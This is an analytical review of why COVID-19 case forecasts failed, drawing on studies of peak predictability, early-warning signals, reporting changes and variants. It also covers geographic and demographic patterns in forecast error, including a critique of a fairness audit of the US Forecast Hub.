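Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, argue that nobody can calculate the date of a peak with certainty before it happens. They add a lockdown to a simple compartmental model. Uninfected people enter confinement at a daily rate $q$ and leave it at a daily rate $p$, for instance because they have essential jobs or break the rules. In the long run, a share $p/(p+q)$ of them is outside confinement. Let $R_0$ be the number of people one infected person would infect without a lockdown, and $r+\mu$ the daily rate at which infected people recover or die. The number of active cases then eventually grows at the daily rate

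$$\left(R_0\,\frac{p}{p+q}-1\right)(r+\mu).$$

If the growth rate under lockdown is negative, cases peak and then fall, but if it is positive, the lockdown only slows the epidemic, which continues until too few people are left to infect. The two cases are hard to tell apart because people enter confinement gradually, which bends the curve in both.

With the values that Castro and colleagues estimated for Spain, including a $p$ of 0.007 per day, active cases are growing by 14% a day eighteen days into the lockdown. With a $p$ of 0.001 and everything else the same, they are growing by 13% a day, and the totals differ by only 9%. Noise in the data could easily hide such a difference. Yet cases peak on day 54 with the lower $p$, while with the higher $p$ the lockdown never makes them peak, and they end up doubling about once a month.

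The researchers fitted the model to Spanish data up to 29 March 2020, 18 days after schools and universities closed. The fit gave a probability of only 26% that the lockdown would produce a peak at all. That probability was conditional on the measures staying the same, but the government also closed all non-essential businesses on 30 March, so the peak in active cases around 18 April is a poor test of it. The end of the wave was also hard to predict. Even with data up to three weeks after the peak, the estimates of when active cases would fall below 1,000 spanned about three months.

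The 26% is better read as an illustration than as a measurement, because it depends on the model's assumptions. The model treats the number of infected people as tiny compared with the population, which is reasonable for the spring of 2020 but less so for later waves, when growing immunity could also help to end a rise. It assumes that authorities detect a constant share of infections. It also starts with almost no information about $p$ and $q$, allowing each to be anything from 0 to 5 per day, so the 26% reflects what one can learn from the case curve alone. Some of the fitted values are not biologically realistic. Taken literally, they mean that an infected person stays infectious for 48 days and infects 20 others. Castro and colleagues acknowledge that such parameters are only "effective" values that make a simple model fit.

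They also claim that bad data are not to blame, since the uncertainty remained when they fitted the model to artificial data without noise. This is only partly convincing. The possible paths still fanned out widely, but clean data helped a lot in predicting whether there would be a peak at all. The lockdown could not stop the artificial epidemic, and the fitted model gave only a 3% probability that it would.

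Platt, Parida and Zalloua (2021) show mathematically in *Lies, Gosh Darn Lies, and not enough good statistics* that growth before the peak does not determine the parameters of an epidemic model. During exponential growth, infections, recoveries and hospitalizations soon increase in fixed proportion to one another. More weeks of data then mostly confirm the doubling time, and many different sets of parameters can produce the same doubling time.

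*Mathematical appraisal of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron epidemic outbreak in unprecedented Shanghai lockdown* reports an apparent counterexample, a forecast completed on 10 April 2022 that correctly put the turning point on 13 April. But this was only three days ahead, under a strict lockdown already in force, and Castro and colleagues accept that forecasts can be reliable over a short horizon. One success is also little evidence of how often such forecasts fail. Even recognizing a turn after it happens takes time. In an analysis of the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto, *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* found that its method could detect three turning points only 10, 5 and 7 days after they occurred.

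Chance also adds some uncertainty. *Limits to Forecasting Precision for Outbreaks of Directly Transmitted Diseases* models outbreaks that are dying out on average, assuming the forecaster knows every rate exactly. Even then, the standard deviation of the final outbreak size exceeds the mean unless people stop being infectious at more than about 2.4 times the rate at which they infect others. This matters when there are a dozen cases, but much less in a national wave, where chance differences between people average out.

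All this is strong evidence that the date of a peak can't be predicted precisely weeks in advance. It doesn't rule out probabilistic forecasts, which Castro and colleagues recommend. The Hub asked for probabilities, and only for the next few weeks. Near a possible turning point, a forecast that reflected the real uncertainty would have had very wide intervals.

### The search for an earlier signal

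Death forecasts could use reported cases as an early signal. Case forecasts would need something that changes even before people test positive.

*Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?* (McDonald, Bien and colleagues, 2021) tested five such indicators. Three came from medical insurance claims for outpatient visits, one from an online survey that asked people whether they knew someone ill in their community, and one from Google searches about loss of smell or taste. The researchers forecast case rates 7 to 21 days ahead between June and December 2020 in 306 US hospital regions, which are groups of counties that mostly use the same hospitals.

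The researchers' basic model was autoregressive, meaning that it predicted future cases from past cases. It used the current case rate and the rates one and two weeks earlier. The researchers refitted it for each forecast date on the latest 21 days of data. They then added one signal at a time and checked whether the forecasts improved.

The signals improved the forecasts only modestly. The best models had about 20% less error than the naive baseline at the shortest horizons and about 10% less at the longest, but part of that advantage came from the basic model, which also beat the baseline. The gains disappeared when the researchers replaced the signals with random noise, which shows that the signals contained real information.

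The gains also came mostly when case rates were flat or falling. When rates were rising by at least 25% a week, the signals from insurance claims sometimes made forecasts much worse, and only the Google search data improved them on average. Even that improvement is doubtful, because McDonald and colleagues used the search data as if there had been no delay in publishing them, on the grounds that Google could have avoided it. Google began publishing the data in September 2020 and always with a delay of at least a week, so they were the only signal that forecasters could not have had in time. They were also missing for about two thirds of the regions on average, and the researchers filled the gaps with zeros.

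The researchers suggest that results were disappointing during rises because the signals ran ahead of cases less clearly then than in flat or falling periods. They found this by measuring how closely each signal's recent movements matched later movements in cases. Reporting can also erase a lead that should exist. People usually test positive before they go to hospital, but *Assessing the utility of COVID-19 case reports as a leading indicator* found that trends in reported cases in California and Massachusetts were only marginally ahead of trends in hospitalizations.

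This is good evidence that these five signals would not have solved the problem in 2020, but weaker evidence about what is possible in principle, because the models were simple, used one signal each and had the same coefficients in every region. However, McDonald and colleagues doubt that more sophisticated models would change the main conclusion.

Mobility data, mostly from mobile phones, should in theory give even earlier warning, because people meet before they infect each other. Seven of the 26 models that Lopez and colleagues evaluated used such data. But the models differed in so many other ways, and were often described so briefly, that Lopez and colleagues could not isolate the effect of mobility data. Abrar (2026), in *Data-Driven Decision-Making for Societal Systems*, tested this more directly by adding ten mobility datasets to two kinds of county-level model and training each on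 a short and a long window of past data. Abrar concludes that the value of mobility data depends on the task, population and context.

That study measured improvement by the correlation between predicted and reported cases, which is a poor test for this purpose because forecasts that are always half the true number would still correlate perfectly with it. Phone records show how much people move around, but not whether they wear masks or meet indoors. The evidence that mobility data can warn of a turn in cases is therefore weak.

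Wastewater has a clearer advantage because changes in testing do not affect the measurement. Infected people shed the virus in their stool whether or not they take a test. But estimates of how many days wastewater leads cases vary widely. *Wastewater as an early indicator for short-term forecasting COVID-19 hospitalization in Germany* cites lead times of up to 14 days, while *Application of machine learning for multi-community COVID-19 outbreak predictions with wastewater surveillance* cites a reasonable range of zero to six days, depending on how long tests, laboratory work and reporting take.

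The lead can also disappear. *The Crucial Role of Laboratory Medicine* describes a study of two Canadian cities, Ottawa and Hamilton, where virus levels in wastewater ran 5 to 10 days ahead of diagnoses before mass vaccination. Afterwards, wastewater levels correlated more strongly with diagnoses (0.86, up from 0.82, in one city and 0.73, up from 0.66, in the other) but no longer ran ahead of them, which made them less useful for predicting future cases.

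Hill, Alazawi and colleagues (2023), in *Wastewater surveillance provides 10-days forecasting of COVID-19 hospitalizations*, found that wastewater predicted hospitalizations ten days ahead better than case counts or the share of positive tests did. This helps hospitals, but because hospitalizations come later than most positive tests, a signal that is early enough to forecast them can still be too late to forecast cases.

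### When the counting changes

Changes in testing can also distort the growth that forecasters see:

$$\text{growth in reported cases} = \text{growth in infections} \times \text{change in the share detected}.$$

If testing detects a constant share of infections, even a small one, reported cases grow at the same rate as infections. But suppose infections grow 1.3-fold a week while the detected share drops by a fifth each week because laboratories are overwhelmed. Reported cases then grow by only 4% a week (1.3 × 0.8 = 1.04), so a steep wave looks almost flat. Home tests can also reduce the detected share. When testing recovers, reported cases will jump even if infections do not.

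Rosenfeld and Tibshirani, who lead a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University, explain in *Epidemic tracking and forecasting* (2021) that "cases" meant different things in different places. Some places counted only infections confirmed by a laboratory, while others included suspected ones. The date of a case could be when the person was tested, when the case was reported to the authority, or when it was published on a website. Holidays make the counts especially confusing because people travel and mix more, fewer of them see a doctor, and offices process reports late. A dip in reported cases after Thanksgiving could therefore hide the start of a rise in infections. Averaging over a week or two removes the weekend pattern but not the effect of holidays, and it also makes a rise or fall show up later.

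Revisions to case data also make forecasting harder. In the region around Charlotte, North Carolina, a false spike in reported cases remained in the data until a major correction on 19 October 2020. Any model that used the uncorrected figures could have treated the spike as growth.

McDonald and colleagues estimated the effect of data revisions by running their experiment again with the final, corrected data. The results looked up to 10% better than they would have been in real time, and the ranking of the signals changed. For example, two of the insurance signals measured much the same thing and performed about equally well on final data, but in real time one did clearly worse because its early values needed larger revisions. A 10% difference is important when choosing between models, but it is an average over all weeks and is small compared with the fivefold and twelvefold errors that a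 change in growth can cause.

Automatic data cleaning can mistake a real surge for a reporting error. *The Variations of SIkJalpha Model for COVID-19 Forecasting and Scenario Projections* (Srivastava, 2022) describes a model that took part in both the US and the European Hub. To deal with backlogs that authorities released all at once, the program at one stage treated a daily count as an error if it was more than four times the median of roughly the previous 70 days, and replaced it with a value based on neighbouring days. A very steep wave can also exceed that limit. Srivastava switched to checking weekly totals as states stopped reporting every day; Florida, for example, might publish cases only once in two weeks.

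In *Forecasting COVID-19 cases in US states using reconstructed incidence data*, Nash, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) tested whether less frequent reporting made forecasts worse. They took 13 states that had kept up mostly daily reporting from March 2020 to February 2022, added the daily counts into weekly totals, and then used an algorithm to estimate the daily numbers again. The algorithm starts by spreading each week's cases evenly, estimates how fast the epidemic is growing, redistributes the cases to match that growth, and repeats these steps until the result settles. The reconstructed days always add up to the original weekly total.

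The researchers then used both versions of the data to forecast the next four weeks. Their model assumes that each infected person will keep infecting as many others as in the last ten days of data. Overall, forecasts from the reconstructed data were about as accurate as those from the real daily reports, though the daily reports did slightly better in the first months of the pandemic. Both versions gave their worst forecasts in those months and during the Omicron wave.

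This is fairly strong evidence that the loss of daily detail was not a main cause of the failures. But Nash and colleagues added up daily reports to get their weekly totals, so their data didn't have the extra delays and gaps that a real cut in reporting can cause. The experiment also can't show how much changes in the detection rate worsened the forecasts, because both versions of the data contained the same cases. Finding that out would require a separate measure of infections, such as regular tests of a random sample of people.

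### Behaviour, policy and new variants

Even perfect data only describe how infections spread in the past, so forecasts based on them can be wrong when the spread changes. In *Regional now- and forecasting for data reported with delay*, De Nicola, Schneble and colleagues (2020) forecast the next week's cases in all 412 German districts, using a model fitted to the previous 21 days. They compared eight versions of the model between April and December 2020. Errors were small over the summer, when case numbers were low and stable. In October, as the second wave grew, all eight versions predicted too few cases. From November onwards, after Germany had introduced a partial lockdown, all of them predicted too many.

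Some versions of the model included an autoregressive term, which linked each day's cases to those of the day before in the same district, age group and sex. These versions followed the October rise more closely, but then carried the growth into November and overshot by more. The researchers chose a version without this term. It underestimated cases the most in October but overestimated them by far the least later, and it had the smallest errors over the whole second wave. A model that reacts quickly to a rise also tends to extend it for too long.

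None of the versions included information about policy or behaviour. De Nicola and colleagues therefore suggest reading the November forecasts as an estimate of what would have happened without the lockdown, so that the gap between forecast and outcome could measure the lockdown's effect. That would only work if the model were accurate when policy did not change, and its errors in October, before the lockdown, show that it could be badly wrong for other reasons. The timing fits with the lockdown causing the overshoot, but people may also have become more careful on their own as cases rose.

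Few US forecasts allowed for such reactions, and it is not obvious how they could have. Rosenfeld and Tibshirani point out that hardly any public data exist on whether people follow rules and recommendations. Even with such data, forecasters would need new models of how people respond to an epidemic, and the two researchers are unsure whether these would work.

People may also react to the forecasts themselves. If a model predicts a surge and the government closes restaurants in response, the forecast can turn out too high because the closures prevented some of the predicted cases. According to *Perspectives on model forecasts of the 2014–2015 Ebola epidemic in West Africa*, alarming early estimates probably set off the strong international response to that epidemic. Such an effect is much harder to show for weekly COVID-19 case forecasts, since governments and the public were also reacting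 to rising case counts, full hospitals and the news. If warnings led people to be careful, forecasts should have been too high during rises, but most US forecasts were too low. Reactions to forecasts may have contributed to some overshooting at peaks, but they can't explain why models missed the start of a wave.

Forecasters can partly anticipate how new variants will change transmission. The SIkJalpha model splits cases by variant and assumes that the ratio of a new variant to the old one grows at a constant exponential rate. This allowed it to predict surges before total cases rose. Srivastava reports that the model was often right about an upcoming surge but overestimated its size, as in California before the Omicron wave. The model's errors were close to those of the Hub's ensemble until the end of 2021, but its case forecasts were poor just before and during the rise of Omicron, more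 so in the US than in Europe.

Srivastava suspects that sparse data on variants in individual US states were responsible. With so few samples, a small chance error can greatly change the forecast. In a hypothetical state with 10,000 weekly cases, 200 are a new variant that triples every week, while the old variant stays level. After four weeks, the total will be 26,000. Laboratories determine which variant is in each of 200 samples a week, so they should find about 4 samples of the new variant in the first week and 12 in the second. If by chance they find 3 in the first week and 12 in the second, the variant seems to be quadrupling, and the forecast from the same 200 cases is 61,000.

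Sparse data may not fully explain the errors, because chance should produce underestimates as well as overestimates. Forecasts may also be too high because people become more cautious as a surge begins, or because overwhelmed test sites detect a smaller share of infections. In the second case, a forecast that is too high for reported cases could be closer to the actual number of infections. Srivastava did not test these explanations separately, so the evidence for any one of them is suggestive at best.

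The usual scores can also penalize a model that gives this kind of warning. In the example, the flat forecast of 10,000 is wrong by 16,000 cases and the forecast of 61,000 by 35,000, so the flat forecast scores much better, although it did not predict a surge. On a logarithmic scale, the forecast of 61,000 scores better, because it is off by a factor of 2.3 and the flat forecast by a factor of 2.6.

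## In which places were the errors largest?

Most models' forecasts were worst, relative to the baseline, in the places with the fewest people, although errors in raw case numbers are usually largest in the places with the most people. The Hub's ensemble did about as well relative to the baseline in small counties as it did nationally.

### Nation, states and counties

Lopez and colleagues calculated relative WIS separately for the nation, for the states and territories, and for each of the five population groups of counties. Many small counties report few or no cases in a typical week, so they had expected these counties to be easier to forecast. Quiet weeks are just as helpful to the baseline, however, because it repeats the latest count, which is almost always right for a county that has had no cases for a month.

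Most models had higher relative WIS in smaller places. Eleven models beat the baseline nationally, but only seven did in the states and territories. A model from Los Alamos National Laboratory beat the baseline at both levels but did worse than it in the smaller counties.

This tendency has many exceptions. Of the eleven models that made forecasts at every level, three did better in smaller places, one showed no clear pattern, and the ensemble did about equally well at each, so at most six followed the general trend. The ensemble's relative WIS was below 1 in all five county groups, although it combined the same teams' forecasts. Lopez and colleagues also note that forecasters of other infectious diseases have sometimes done better at smaller scales, probably because recent cases predict future cases better for a county than for a state.

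### How much error is unavoidable?

Their main explanation for the trend is chance. Suppose a forecaster knows exactly how many cases to expect next week. The actual count will still differ from that number, because it depends on who happens to meet whom and who happens to take a test. If people become cases independently of one another, the count follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of the expected count $\lambda$. Relative to the expected count, the standard deviation is

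$$\frac{\sqrt{\lambda}}{\lambda} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda}}.$$

A hundred times as many cases therefore means a tenth of the relative error.

| | 10 expected cases | 1,000 expected cases |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 3.2 (32%) | 32 (3.2%) |
| Average miss of the best possible forecast | 2.5 (25%) | 25 (2.5%) |
| 95% interval | 4 to 17 | 938 to 1,062 |

Chance adds error to the baseline too, but it still worsens a model's score relative to the baseline because knowing the trend removes a smaller share of the error when counts are small. Suppose a forecaster knows that the expected count will rise by 30% in a week. In the large place, the expected count rises from 1,000 to 1,300. The baseline misses by about 300 cases on average and the forecaster by about 29, a relative error of 0.10. In the small place, it rises from 10 to 13. The baseline misses by about 4.5 cases and the forecaster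 by about 2.9, so the relative error is 0.63 even though the forecaster is equally good in both places.

Chance can push a good forecaster's relative score towards 1 in this way, but not above it. Models that scored worse than the baseline in small counties must have had other problems. One likely problem is that their intervals were too narrow. The baseline sets the width of its intervals from past changes in the same county, which already include the effects of chance. If a model estimates the expected number of cases well but leaves out the noise around it, the actual number will often fall outside its intervals.

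Real counts also vary more than the Poisson distribution allows, because infections come in clusters. A single outbreak in a nursing home can double a small county's cases. Schoot Uiterkamp, Gösgens and colleagues (2022), in *The role of inter-regional mobility in forecasting SARS-CoV-2 transmission*, forecast cases in all 355 Dutch municipalities and tried both the Poisson and the negative binomial distribution, which allows for such extra variation. The negative binomial did better on practically every output. Its relative standard deviation is

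$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{\lambda} + \frac{1}{r}},$$

where a smaller $r$ means more extra variation. If $r$ is 10, for instance, the relative standard deviation is 45% at 10 expected cases and 32% at 1,000. The Poisson example would then understate the unavoidable error in both places and exaggerate the difference between them.

### Imported infections and irregular reports

In a small place, much can depend on a single infected visitor. The Dutch model has a separate term for this. The expected number of new infections in municipality $i$ on a given day is

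$$\beta_{\text{loc}}\,\frac{S_i}{N_i}\,I_i \;+\; \beta_{\text{mob}}\,\frac{S_i}{N_i}\sum_j (M_{ij}+M_{ji})\,\frac{U_j}{N_j}.$$

$S_i/N_i$ is the share of residents who can still catch the virus, and $I_i$ is the number of infectious residents. $M_{ij}$ is the number of people who travel from $i$ to $j$. $U_j$ is the number of infectious people in $j$ who have not tested positive, so the model assumes they are still travelling. The two $\beta$s measure how easily the virus spreads through local contacts and through travel. In a village with no infectious residents, the first term is zero, so a model without the second term would predict no new infections there. In a city with a thousand infectious residents, a few infectious travellers hardly change the prediction.

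Schoot Uiterkamp and colleagues measured the value of the travel term by making forecasts with and without it for the second half of 2020. They estimated travel from records of where people lived and worked before the pandemic, scaled down with Google data on trips to workplaces. Including travel made most forecasts more accurate until the Dutch government tightened a partial lockdown on 4 November, after which it made practically no difference. This shows that imported infections matter for forecasting, but not that they explain the errors in small places, because the researchers compared the forecasts by squared error in raw case numbers, which depends mostly on the large municipalities.

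Irregular reporting is the third possible explanation. If a county has 10 cases a week and its only laboratory sends one week's results late, the reported counts are 0 and then 20. The same delay would barely show in a state with 5,000 weekly cases. *SPATIALEPIBENCH* (Lyu, Turcan and Wilder, 2026) tested 13 forecasting methods on 11 epidemic datasets, most of them about COVID-19, and compared each method with a naive forecast that repeats the last value. Many methods' errors fell by 10–25% when zeros and outliers were left out of the scoring. Some of the zeros were probably real, though, and the test did not compare small regions with large ones.

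All three explanations are plausible, and they probably work together. None of these studies measured how much each contributes.

### Small counties in California

White, McCorvie and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the accuracy of California county level COVID-19 hospitalization forecasts*, found a similar pattern for a different target, the number of COVID-19 patients in hospital on a given day (the hospital census). The researchers, at the state's health department, evaluated forecasts for 55 of California's 58 counties from February 2021 to February 2022. The other three lacked forecasts, hospital figures or both. Because the models differed in how they represented uncertainty, the researchers scored only the median forecasts. They averaged the absolute error over the next 7, 14 or 21 days and divided it by the county's normal hospital capacity. By this measure, being off by two patients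 in a county with 20 beds is a 10% error, the same as being off by 500 in a county with 5,000 beds.

On this measure, the state's ensemble had larger and more variable errors in less populous counties at all three horizons. The researchers fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the error against population. They describe the relationship as negative, although they print the slope, $1.7\times10^{-7}$, without a minus sign. If they used natural logarithms, each additional million residents goes with about 16% less error, and the predicted difference between a county of 10,000 people and one of 500,000 is only 8%. The line therefore mostly describes how the few very large counties differ from the rest and is a poor guide to differences among the smaller ones. The very small p-value adds little, because daily forecasts with a 14-day horizon are far from independent.

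Chance may explain part of the result, as White and colleagues acknowledge, since they scored only medians and so gave no credit for wide intervals. But fewer models also made forecasts for small counties. COVID NearTerm, the model with the best record in head-to-head comparisons, made none for any county in the rural north, so the ensemble there did not include it.

Losing one model from an ensemble matters most when there are only a few. In *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026) built ensembles of every possible size from the models that had forecast cases and deaths in five European countries. The typical score usually improved most between two and four models, and more slowly or not at all after that. Larger ensembles also differed less from one another, so the choice of models mattered less. The California study covers only four individual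 models, so its counties are in the range where an extra model helps most. However, the five European countries are all large or medium-sized, so the exact numbers may not apply to a rural county.

### The Dutch counter-example

Schoot Uiterkamp and colleagues saw no such concentration of errors in the Netherlands. They mapped their two-week forecasts for eight dates, most of them about a week after a change in the rules. Usually only a few municipalities had large errors, and the rest of the error was spread "quite evenly". The main exception was the forecast of 21 October 2020, a week after the partial lockdown began, but even then large errors occurred both in northern municipalities with few infections and in eastern ones with many.

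The researchers also warn against reading too much into errors per 100,000 residents. These varied widely between municipalities in July and August 2020, when many places had few cases or none. If the forecast for a village of 1,000 people is one case and three are reported, the error is 200 per 100,000. If the forecast for a city of 800,000 is off by 400 cases, the error is 50 per 100,000. On a map of these rates, the village's forecast would look worse, although chance alone could easily explain two extra cases there and could hardly explain a difference of 400 in the city.

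The Dutch result is weaker evidence than the American one. It is based on inspecting maps and charts from eight dates, covers a single model, and includes neither a baseline nor a test of whether error depends on population. But it shows that small places don't always have unusually large errors. The Netherlands may also be easier to forecast because it is densely populated and people travel a lot between its municipalities, while rural counties in the United States can be far more isolated.

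### Differences between states

Lopez and colleagues found that the baseline beat more models in Colorado, Kansas and Puerto Rico than elsewhere in the United States, and fewer in Mississippi, South Carolina and West Virginia. Population size does not explain which states were hard to forecast. West Virginia has less than a third of Colorado's population. A state can also look hard in this comparison because the baseline did well there, for example if cases changed slowly. Scores varied more between teams than between places. Only two models, one of them the ensemble, did at least as well as the baseline in every state and territory.

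States with similar scores tended to lie next to each other. Lopez and colleagues measured this with Moran's $I$, a kind of correlation between each place's value and those of its neighbours:

$$I = \frac{n}{\sum_i\sum_j w_{ij}} \cdot \frac{\sum_i\sum_j w_{ij}\,(x_i-\bar{x})(x_j-\bar{x})}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}.$$

Here $x_i$ is the relative WIS in state $i$, $\bar{x}$ is the average over all $n$ states, and in the simplest version $w_{ij}$ is 1 if states $i$ and $j$ share a border and 0 if they don't. The product in the numerator is positive when two neighbours are both above average or both below it. Values clearly above zero therefore mean that similar scores cluster geographically, and values near zero mean no such pattern.

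In the contiguous United States, neighboring states tended to have similar relative WIS for the ensemble. Moran's $I$, which measures this clustering, was 0.36, with a p-value of 0.001, meaning that only about one in a thousand random arrangements of the scores would be this strongly clustered. For comparison, four states in a row with scores of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 have a Moran's $I$ of 0.33, while the same scores in the order 0.7, 1.0, 0.8, 0.9 give −0.87. Many of the teams' own models also showed some clustering.

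This clustering may mean that the models left out useful information. A forecast based only on a state's own past cases will miss the warning from a surge in a neighbouring state, and so will similar forecasts for other states in the region. But errors would also cluster if neighbouring states had similar epidemics. When a new variant reaches several of them in the same month, forecasts for all of them can fail together even if every model uses all the available data. Lopez and colleagues mention both possibilities, but the statistic cannot distinguish between them.

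A more direct test is to give models data from neighbouring regions and see whether they improve. Lyu and colleagues tested 11 methods that use information about which regions share a border. They retrained each one regularly on the latest 100 observations and forecast up to four weeks ahead. None beat the naive forecast more than half the time, and almost none had a smaller error even during outbreaks, when neighbours' data should help most. Adding knowledge about epidemics to the models narrowed the gap, but the methods that used neighbours still did no better than those that looked at one region at a time. Lyu and colleagues also had an AI system search for a better model. It tried over 250 ways of using the border information, but all the gains came from changes unrelated to neighbours.

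This makes it less likely that forecasters overlooked an easy improvement. Neighbours' cases could still be useful, because most of the methods were neural networks with very little data to learn from, and the single-region methods also mostly lost to the naive forecast. A shared border is also a crude measure of contact between people. The Dutch model used the number of commuters between each pair of municipalities, which did help.

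### Countries in Europe

*Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* (Sherratt, Gruson and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the European Hub's forecasts from March 2021 to March 2022 for 32 countries, ranging in size from Germany to Liechtenstein. The ensemble's median relative WIS was 0.71, and the middle half of its scores lay between 0.61 and 0.88. These scores cover both cases and deaths, at short and long horizons, so only part of the spread reflects differences between countries. For cases, the ensemble beat at least three quarters of the individual models in 22 countries, but it beat all of them in only three.

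Small countries attracted fewer models here too. Germany received one-week case forecasts from 29 models, while only 12 ever submitted four-week forecasts for Liechtenstein. This gap probably did less harm than the one in California, because an ensemble gains most from an extra model when it has far fewer than 12, though not all 12 took part every week. The researchers did not test whether accuracy depended on a country's population. The best evidence on that comes from Bosse and colleagues, who studied the same Hub and found that scores on the logarithmic scale were only slightly worse for small targets than for large ones.

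If forecasts for small places are less accurate because few forecasters know those places well, models built for a single place should be more accurate. *The influence of model structure and geographic specificity on predictive accuracy* tests this with 181,851 European forecasts from 47 models over two years. After adjusting for how hard each target was to predict, it found that models for a single location did slightly better than models for several, but describes this as a weak signal.

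Whether targeting a single country appears to affect forecast performance can depend on which forecasts are included. In *Relating forecast performance to methodology*, an early draft, Sherratt, Grah and colleagues looked only at deaths and at first left out forecasts made around anomalous data. They later restored these forecasts, arguing that local knowledge should help most at such moments, since a local team may know that a backlog of reports is coming. This lowered the p-value for the effect of targeting a single country from 0.39 to 0.02 in an analysis that ignored differences between individual models. The main analysis showed no effect with or without these forecasts.

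### What an average over places hides

A national forecast can be accurate even when the state forecasts are wrong, because the states' errors can cancel. For example, a model that predicts 2,000 cases too many in Texas and 2,000 too few in Ohio can still get the national total right. When forecasts for neighbouring states are all too high or all too low in the same week, their errors do not cancel.

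Averages over groups of counties can also hide local errors. The ensemble's relative WIS was steady across the five groups in the US evaluation, but each group contains more than 600 counties, so the forecasts may still have been poor in many individual counties.

The model with the best statewide average can also be the wrong choice for a particular county. In California, a simple growth model run by the state health department ranked fourth statewide, behind COVID NearTerm, another individual model and the ensemble. But it ranked first in twelve counties, where health officials would have done better to use it than any of the three ranked above it statewide.

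## Did forecasts serve some population groups worse than others?

Case forecasts had somewhat larger errors per resident in US counties with more Hispanic residents and in counties outside metropolitan areas. Errors were smaller in counties with more Asian residents, and the share of Black residents made little difference overall. Most of this evidence comes from *Auditing the fairness of the US COVID-19 forecast hub's case prediction models*, published in 2025 by Saad Mohammad Abrar and four colleagues. The differences are far smaller than the team's interpretation suggests. They also don't show that the models worked less well for Hispanic people, because places with more cases tend to have larger errors no matter how good the model is.

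### What error parity requires

Error parity is the fairness criterion that forecast errors should be equally large across population groups. Awasthi, Abrar and colleagues (2026) describe two ways to test for it in *Fairness Correction in COVID-19 Predictive Models Using Demographic Optimization*. Hard error parity holds if the groups' average errors do not differ significantly. Soft error parity measures how close the groups are by dividing, for example, the average error in mostly Hispanic counties by the average error in mostly White counties. A ratio closer to 1 is fairer. The researchers also built DemOpts, a training method designed to bring a model closer to parity.

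The argument for the criterion is that officials used case forecasts to decide on hospital beds and stay-at-home orders, so communities with less accurate forecasts would more often get too little help, or restrictions they did not need.

But error parity ignores the direction of an error. A forecast that is 200 cases too low can have the same loss as one that is 200 too high, although only the first leaves a hospital short of beds. A team could also reach parity by worsening its forecasts for White counties. In a very large dataset, almost any difference is statistically significant. In the audit, models that used mobility data had an error only 0.4% lower than models that did not, yet the p-value was below 0.001.

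### How the audit worked

The researchers used forecasts for 3,067 counties by 36 teams from July 2020 to October 2022. They averaged each forecast's pinball loss over the seven quantiles, which gives half the WIS, and divided the result by the county's population.

Since the Hub's forecasts were for whole counties, and many counties had no usable case counts by race, the researchers estimated how the error in a county depends on who lives there:

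$$\log \mathbb{E}\left[\sqrt{L}\right] = \alpha + \beta_H H + \beta_B B + \beta_A A + \text{controls}.$$

Here $L$ is the loss per resident, and $H$, $B$ and $A$ are the shares of Hispanic, Black and Asian residents. White residents are the reference group. The controls include the state, the share of people aged 65 and over, the forecast horizon, the phase of the pandemic, the kind of model and whether it used mobility data. The researchers also wanted to control for nine health conditions, but kept only asthma, obesity and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) because the rest overlapped too much with other variables. A second regression replaced the racial and ethnic shares with three levels of urbanization.

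Controlling for the state is a strength because the regression then mostly compares counties within the same state, which shared a health department and many of the same rules. The regression also improves on the first version of the study, *Auditing the Fairness of COVID-19 Forecast Hub's Case Prediction Models*. In that version, Abrar, Awasthi and colleagues (2024) mainly gave each county a single label, such as "Black" if more than half of its residents were Black, so a county at 51% counted the same as one at 95%.

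To keep a long tail of very large losses from dominating the regression, the researchers removed the largest 1% of losses and took the square root of the rest. The removed losses include the worst forecast failures. If those were concentrated in rural or heavily Hispanic counties, the audit understates the gaps.

### How large are the differences?

The regression produced a multiplier of 1.216 for the Hispanic share, which the researchers interpret as 21.6% more error for every additional percentage point of Hispanic residents. That can't be right, because a county with 50 points more Hispanic residents than another would then have a square-root loss about 18,000 times as large ($1.216^{50}$) and a loss more than 300 million times as large.

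The multiplier of 1.216 makes sense only if the regression measured shares on a scale from 0 to 1, so that it compares a county with no Hispanic residents to one where everyone is Hispanic. Other results from the regression fit this reading. The multiplier for people aged 65 and over, which the paper describes as a proportion, is 1.214, and a 21% increase in error for each extra percentage point of older residents would be just as implausible. Obesity and COPD have multipliers of 1.003 and 1.046 and much smaller standard errors, as expected for variables measured in percentage points.

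The 21.6% also refers to the square root of the loss. Squaring the multiplier of 1.216 shows that the loss itself is 1.48 times as high across the full range from 0 to 100%. This is exact only if the square-root loss varies by the same proportion around its average in both counties. For a difference of 50 points, halving the range cancels out the squaring, so the loss is about 22% higher.

| County characteristic | Multiplier on the square-root loss | Comparison | Approximate difference in loss |
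|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic share | 1.216 | 10 points higher | +4% |
| Black share | 0.976 | 10 points higher | −0.5% |
| Asian share | 0.515 | 10 points higher | −12% |
| Small or medium metropolitan area | 1.027 | instead of a large one | +5% |
| Outside metropolitan areas | 1.065 | instead of a large one | +13% |

Forecasting two weeks ahead instead of one raises the loss by about 25%, slightly more than a 50-percentage-point difference in the Hispanic share does. Forecasting four weeks ahead raises it by 69%.

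The abstract's statement that minority groups are "often associated with higher prediction errors" is too broad, because in the main regression it is true of only one of the three groups. The researchers left Native American, Pacific Islander and multiracial residents out of the regression because most counties have very few of them. The reference group therefore includes these residents along with White residents, and the equation treats a mostly Native American county as if it were mostly White.

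The result for Asian residents needs particular caution. In the median county only 0.7% of residents are Asian, and no county has an Asian majority, so a multiplier for a fully Asian county extrapolates far beyond the data. Asian residents are also concentrated in and around big cities. Because race and urbanization are in separate regressions, the low errors in counties with more Asian residents may partly reflect the size of those counties, since chance adds less error per resident in large counties.

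### More cases mean more error

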